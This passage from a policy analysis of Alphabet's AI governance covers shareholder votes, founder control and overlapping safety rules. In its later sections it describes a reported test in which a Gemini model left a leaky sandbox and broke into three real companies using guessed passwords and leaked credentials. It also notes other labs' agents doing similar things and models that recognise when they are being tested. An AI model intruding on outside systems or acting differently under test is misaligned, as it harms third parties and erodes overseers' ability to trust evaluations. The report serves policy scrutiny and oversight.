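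| Water use | Environmental reports already cover it | None | 1.5% |

The board did not name the Frontier Safety Framework in any of these replies. The omission is understandable in the replies about water and training data, which the framework does not cover, but more surprising in the reply to SHARE, where the board could have explained which directors review the framework's yearly assessment.

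In its reply on data, the board gave new information about an "auditable" system that records all of Google's AI models and applications and the origins of their data. Shareholders cannot inspect this system. It may help Google comply with the law, but it does not give investors what the proposal asked for.

### Estimating support among other shareholders

If the founders cast 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal that receives 15% support overall, all of that support comes from the other 49%, so about 31% (15/49) of the other votes favor it. In general, if a group casting a fraction *f* of the votes opposes a proposal with overall support *s*, support among the remaining votes is *s*/(1 − *f*).

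Alphabet's founders hold 52.7% of its total votes, but their share of the votes cast is larger because many small shareholders do not vote. If Page and Brin voted all their shares in 2026, they cast about 60% of the votes counted on these proposals. Together, all Class B holders would have cast about 68%.

| 2026 proposal | Overall support | Without the founders | Without any Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
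| One vote per share | 31.1% | 79% | 96% |
| Data used for AI | 12.2% | 31% | 38% |
| Misinformation | 9.3% | 23% | 29% |
| Data privacy and surveillance | 6.0% | 15% | 19% |
| Board oversight of AI | 3.7% | 9% | 11% |
| Water use | 1.5% | 4% | 5% |

The last column uses the method from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so both adjusted columns are estimates, and the real figures would differ if some Class B holders abstained or supported a proposal.

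The same method, using the 2026 number of Class B shares, gives about 43% for the 2025 proposal on targeted advertising, the highest estimate for any AI proposal in 2025 or 2026. Even without the founders' votes, all the AI proposals in those years would therefore have failed, while the one on equal voting would have passed easily.

The founders' votes also count towards the SEC's minimums for resubmitting a proposal, which are 5%, 15% and 25% of all votes. At the 2026 turnout, these were equal to about 15%, 46% and 77% of the votes outside Class B. The proposal on AI data has now been voted on twice, and its 12.2% support is below the 15% required after a second vote. Alphabet could probably exclude a similar proposal in 2027, although more than a third of outside votes seem to have favoured it. A company without controlling founders could not do this with the same level of outside support.

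### What a proposal can and cannot achieve

Shareholder proposals most reliably produce a published reply. Without the proposals from SHARE and Zevin, the board would have had little reason to explain in its proxy statement how it divides responsibility for AI, or to describe how Google Cloud handles government requests. The replies also carry more legal weight than a company blog post because they appear in a proxy statement. If a serious failure later led to a lawsuit, shareholders could quote the board's claim that all directors oversee AI risk.

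A vote also shows directors how concerned shareholders are. Directors can calculate that a misinformation proposal had 29% support from outside investors, which shows more concern than the official 9%. Shareholders can send a stronger signal by opposing a director. John Hennessy, the board's chair, was re-elected in 2026 with 85% overall but only about 54% without Class B votes, by the same estimate.

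Sometimes a proponent withdraws a proposal because the company agrees to part of it. Such agreements are hard to count because a withdrawn proposal usually doesn't appear in the proxy statement. Alphabet says it talks to proponents directly, and complains that some keep their proposals on the ballot "despite making headway" to gain publicity. Proponents may see this differently, since a public vote is one of the few forms of pressure they have. The founders' control weakens the proponents' position in these talks, because the board knows it will win the vote if the founders agree with it.

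Shareholder proposals cannot stop a release or change a safety threshold. A proposal that asked Google to hold back a particular model would probably count as micromanagement. Shareholders also cannot check whether a report they receive is complete. The board could answer a request for a report on AI risk by restating the Responsible AI Progress Report, which is more or less what it did in these replies.

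A proposal about severe risks would have the best chance if it concerned oversight and disclosure. For example, shareholders could ask Alphabet to state each year which board committee receives frontier safety assessments and whether any model has reached a critical capability level (CCL). No proposal on the 2025 or 2026 ballot addressed the severe risks the framework covers. Investors may regard these risks as too technical or remote, or may be waiting to see what the White House accord produces.

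### Founder control and long-term safety

NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan and Mercy Investment Services want Alphabet to move to one vote per share over about seven years. Their proposal received 31.1% of the vote in 2026. Support has hardly changed since 2023, when it was about 30.7%, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023). The proponents argue that investors who supply the money should have an equal voice. They also say the founders' extra votes allowed Alphabet's predecessor to create the non-voting Class C shares against the wishes of other shareholders.

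The board answers that the structure protects the company from short-term pressure. It quotes the founders' 2004 IPO letter, in which they promised a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons".

This argument could apply to safety. If Google delayed a dangerous model, it would lose revenue at once, but investors wouldn't see the accident it had prevented. They might lose patience, especially if a rival released a similar model. At most companies they could then replace the directors or support a takeover, but at Alphabet they could do neither against the founders' wishes, so Page and Brin could remain cautious for years.

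It is also doubtful that other shareholders would be more careful. By the estimate above, only about 11% of outside votes supported formal committee oversight of AI. Many outside shareholders own shares in several AI companies and might prefer that none of those companies slow down.

The case against founder control is that it also protects bad judgement, since outside shareholders cannot overrule Page and Brin if the two want to take more risk. In February 2025, according to press reports, Brin told Gemini staff in a memo that the final race to AGI was under way and that Google's products had too many filters. He was probably talking about everyday refusals, not safeguards against biological weapons, but the memo suggests that a founder's influence can favour speed.

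The board also defended the structure in terms of returns, writing that several classes of shares let management "take calculated risks in furtherance of maximizing long-term returns". Shareholders would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so even a patient owner could accept too much risk.

Independent directors are a limited check on the founders, whose votes decide whether the directors keep their seats. Members of the Risk Committee could still object to a release, investigate it or resign in protest, but founders determined to go ahead could replace them.

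On balance, the founders' voting control makes safety depend heavily on what two people believe, and neither has made a binding promise about how he will use his votes. Ending the founders' control would not guarantee more caution, and a seven-year transition might come too late for the next few generations of models. Alphabet could reduce the danger sooner by giving independent directors the authority to block the release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level.

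The founders also need each other's votes, because neither has a majority alone. Assuming Brin opposed the equal-voting proposal in 2026, his support would have raised its vote to about 60%, enough to pass. The same switch would have raised the proposal on AI data to only about 41%.

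## Overlaps and gaps between the rules

In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into the computer systems of three companies during a test of its hacking skills. Several of Google's rules are relevant to such tests, but none clearly governed this one.

### The test intrusions of May 2026

Gemini's hacking of three companies was the first known case of a Google model doing this on its own, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates models for several AI developers, ran the test. It was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve information from it.

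Irregular told Gemini to get data from an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. Irregular had also mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* describes three runs. In one, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it searched the web for the company's name, found login details in public repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems.

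Google says the model stopped each time, once it detected that it had entered a real company's system. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had misidentified the sites as part of the test. Google declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini, so outsiders can't check what made the model stop.

Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same fault at Irregular had affected tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all three companies announced their incidents before Google did. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public had taken the incidents for separate breakouts. Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked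 about it.

Alphabet's quarterly report of 22 July did not mention the intrusions. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, so Google probably heard from Irregular after Alphabet had signed the report, though perhaps only a few days later.

Google said it did not announce the incident because the model had done no damage and the company's safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. That comparison is weak because these three companies had not invited outsiders to look for flaws, as companies that offer bug bounties do.

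Google told the federal authorities and made sure the three companies knew. Adkins also said Google had worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing processes, but she did not mention any changes to Google's own. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs and found three incidents connected with Irregular. A similar search by Google would be useful because it learned of the May intrusions only when its supplier reported them, but press reports of Google's statement don't mention one.

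### Which rules applied to the test

| Rule | Before the test | During the test | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google assesses new frontier models and may use outside testers | No threshold for accidents | Google may use incidents to update its risk assessments |
| AI Principles | General commitment to testing, oversight and due diligence | The same | No duty to report |
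| Launch review | Applies to releases | Does not apply | Reviewers could consider the incident at the next release |
| Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Guidance on limiting an agent's powers | Guidance on detecting unusual activity | Guidance on updating controls |
| Prohibited Use Policy and Gemini guidelines | Do not apply | Written for customers and the Gemini app | Do not apply |
| California's SB 53 | Google must publish a safety framework | Does not apply | No report required, since nobody was hurt |
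| Securities law | Does not apply | Does not apply | Disclosure if the incident is material to investors |

The Frontier Safety Framework is the most relevant of these, but the accident falls between its risk domains. The cyber domain covers people who use a model to carry out an attack, and nobody at Irregular meant to attack a real company. The misalignment domain covers models that undermine human control, but Gemini seems to have pursued the goal it was given, in the wrong place.

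The framework also has no rules for a tester's network. It mentions sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely) only as a possible measure at Security Level 2+ for handling untrusted inputs. That measure protects Google's model from outside threats, but in May the model itself was a danger to others.

The framework required little of Google after the incident. Google DeepMind says it tries to learn from incidents in its four risk domains, but it sets no deadline for this. The framework's disclosure clause covers only models that have reached a critical capability level (CCL), and Google had not reported any such model. Google therefore did more than the framework required by telling the authorities, and it did not break its own rules by waiting about seven weeks to tell the public. During those weeks, on 2 September, it launched its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. The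 first partners could not have known from Google's public statements that a Gemini model had broken into real companies.

Of these rules, SAIF most directly addresses the cause of the accident. One of its principles is that agents' powers should be carefully limited, and an agent without internet access cannot reach a real company. But SAIF is guidance, and the test environment belonged to Irregular. Google's contract with Irregular may have set conditions for the environment, but neither company has published the terms.

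#### The reporting threshold in California

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but no one has reported that Gemini did so.

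A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services confirmed to Mission Local that the threshold is high, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI did not have to report the much larger attack on Hugging Face either, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

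On the day Google confirmed the intrusions, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to widen the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He wanted the recommendations by 16 November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If such a duty had existed in July, Google would probably have had to report by mid-August. The public might still have learned nothing, because public records requests don't cover these reports. CalMatters (2025) notes that the state shares them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed, and that in 2027 it will begin publishing its own report on incidents.

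### Eight risks compared

The table below shows which rules apply to each of eight risks, and which one decides the outcome when there are several.

| Risk | Frontier Safety Framework | Other rules | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | CBRN CCL and tracked capability level (TCL) | Prohibited Use Policy, Gemini guidelines, launch review | The strictest safeguard |
| Cyber misuse | Cyber CCL | Prohibited Use Policy; Fairwind terms for approved defenders | The strictest safeguard, except that Google lifts cyber filters for some Fairwind partners |
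| Theft of model weights | A recommended security level for each CCL | SAIF, for all models | Both: the framework sets the goal and SAIF guides the work |
| Prompt injection | None, unless an attacker uses it to cause severe harm | SAIF, launch review | SAIF, as guidance |
| Harm to a vulnerable user | None | Gemini guidelines, Prohibited Use Policy, launch review | The content rules |
| Military use by an authorised customer | Assessment of the model, but no rule on the use | AI Principles, the customer's contract | The contract, once Google has signed it |
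| Internal use for AI research | Two CCLs, and approval of high-risk use | AI Principles, reports under SB 53 | The framework; the law adds a report |
| Accidents in testing | Learning from incidents afterwards | SAIF, as guidance | None |

The rules overlap most where someone misuses a model to cause mass harm, and they cover the least where nobody intends any harm, as in the May test.

Harm to vulnerable users is a less obvious gap. Suppose a person in a mental health crisis talks to Gemini every night and its answers make the crisis worse. The content rules apply to each answer, and reviewers could have asked for better protection before launch. The framework's CCL for harmful manipulation does not apply, because it requires harm at severe scale. If the app slightly worsened the mental health of a million lonely people, the total harm might be severe, but the framework treats manipulation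 as a misuse risk, and no one would be misusing the model. Unless the launch review does so, no one would have to assess the total harm.

California's SB 53 fills part of a gap in how the framework covers AI research inside the company. The framework sets no fixed date for assessing a model that only Google's staff use. SB 53 requires Google to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to the website of Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Because this covers only assessments that have been done, a company that has done little assessment has little to summarise, although regular empty reports would look odd to officials.

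### When two rules apply to the same model

Because the framework sets only a minimum, the stricter rule wins in the simplest cases.

Google could approve a model under the Frontier Safety Framework even if its safeguards against biological misuse fall short of the company's other rules. Suppose a Gemini model reaches the framework's critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a rival's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. Google's staff could conclude under the framework that releasing the Gemini model adds little danger, even if its filters miss some requests. The Gemini guidelines would still count weapon guides as content the app should avoid, and launch reviewers could still require better filters.

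No published Google rule overrides the Frontier Safety Framework. Staff cannot, for instance, cite the AI Principles to release a model that fails the framework's test on the grounds that its benefits are enormous. However, a team under pressure could argue for one of the framework's own exceptions, such as parity with other developers' security.

Contracts are the hardest case. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the Pentagon's request. If the model had reached a CCL, Google's governance function would have to accept the remaining risk before release, and a later filter change could undermine that judgement. The framework does not cover what happens if Google has already promised the change to a customer. There is no conflict for a model below every CCL, since the framework requires no particular filters for it.

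The idea of a minimum also assumes that safeguards run from weak to strong on a single scale, which is often untrue:

- Monitoring a user's conversations for months makes it easier to spot someone who is slowly planning a biological attack. It also weakens the privacy that Google promises in its principles.
- A realistic hacking test gives better evidence about a model's abilities. Irregular argued after the breaches that models need internet access for a full test, CyberScoop reported. But internet access is also what let the models reach real companies.

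In the second example, the framework favours a realistic test, because Google aims to test the systems that people are likely to build with a model. SAIF favours tight limits on what an agent can reach. Neither rule is simply stricter than the other. A sensible solution would be to limit the model to a list of approved sites and have someone watch the test, but Google's published rules do not require this.

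### Who can enforce each rule

| Rule | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google; California's attorney general; the European Commission, through the AI Act | Refusing a release; fines |
| AI Principles and launch review | Google | Refusing or changing a project |
| SAIF | Google; a customer, if a contract includes it | Internal controls; a claim for breach of contract |
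| Prohibited Use Policy | Google, against users | Restricting the account |
| Gemini guidelines | Google | Changing the model or its filters |
| Customer agreements | Google and the customer | Ending the agreement; a claim for damages |
| Form 10-K and proxy statement | The SEC and shareholders | Penalties; lawsuits |
| White House accord | Nobody | None |

Google wrote these rules and is the only enforcer of most of them. Customers can hold Google to a contract, but a typical user's contract mainly limits what the user may do. The SEC protects investors, so it could act if Alphabet misled them about the framework, but not merely because Google released a dangerous model.

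The companies that Gemini broke into would have few options, because they had no agreement with Google covering the test and SB 53 does not let private parties sue over a developer's failure to comply. They would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence, and show that they had suffered a loss. Employees, however, can sue under SB 53 if a developer retaliates against them for disclosing a catastrophic risk.

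#### Legal weight in California and Europe

Unlike the AI Principles, a safety framework is something Google is legally required to publish. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Google easily meets the second condition and almost certainly the first. It must publish a framework, put it into practice and review it every year, and the state can fine it for materially false statements about its compliance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, commits companies to adopt a safety framework for their most powerful models and share it with the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. No comparable law requires Google to have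 AI Principles or follow them, so it could delete the weapons pledge in 2025 without asking or notifying anyone.

The legal weight still depends on what Google writes. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that SB 53 did not prescribe any particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A vague framework is therefore easier to comply with than a precise one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report Ziosi co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach on the grounds that companies have much of the expertise and government bodies can check their claims. The report lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California faces as it implements the law. Newsom's September order also sought recommendations on independent verification of the frameworks, which suggests that verification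 is still the weaker part of the approach.

### Whether several layers make Google safer

Google has a good case for keeping several sets of rules. A single document for every risk would be too general to deal with biological weapons or too demanding for a photo editor. Separate rules let specialists in security, content and dangerous capabilities work on what they know, and Google can change a filter quickly without revising the framework. One team may also catch a risk that another misses.

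The May test gives this argument some support. The barrier around the test failed, and Google says the model's training then limited the harm. Adkins said "the model acted appropriately".

There is reason to be less confident, because Gemini stopped only after entering the systems, and Anthropic's Claude did not stop when it realised it was dealing with real companies, according to ETV Bharat. Gemini's restraint also depended on telling a real company from a simulated one. Gemini 4 Argon's skill at noticing tests, which thezvi described, might therefore make it more careful when a test goes wrong, but that skill also makes its test results harder to trust.

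Critics say the number of layers is part of the problem, because each team can assume that a risk belongs to someone else. Since the intrusions, frontierrisk's complaint about unclear responsibility also applies to Google's suppliers. Observers cited by The Tribune called them a serious breakdown in containment. Constantin argues that one faulty test environment is mainly a failure of supplier management, a less alarming explanation than four laboratories losing control of their models. But Google chose the supplier and provided the model, and its published rules do not identify anyone at Google who had to check that the environment was closed.

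The critics are more persuasive on accidents than on misuse. For biological misuse, the different rules lead to the same filters and account checks, so confusion about which rule applies does little harm. For testing, no rule required anyone to act before the intrusions, and afterwards Google could decide for itself whether the public needed to know. Google could solve most of this by making one named role responsible for containment in every hacking test, including suppliers' tests, and by setting a deadline for publishing any incident that affects an outside company. Merging the documents would not solve the problem.
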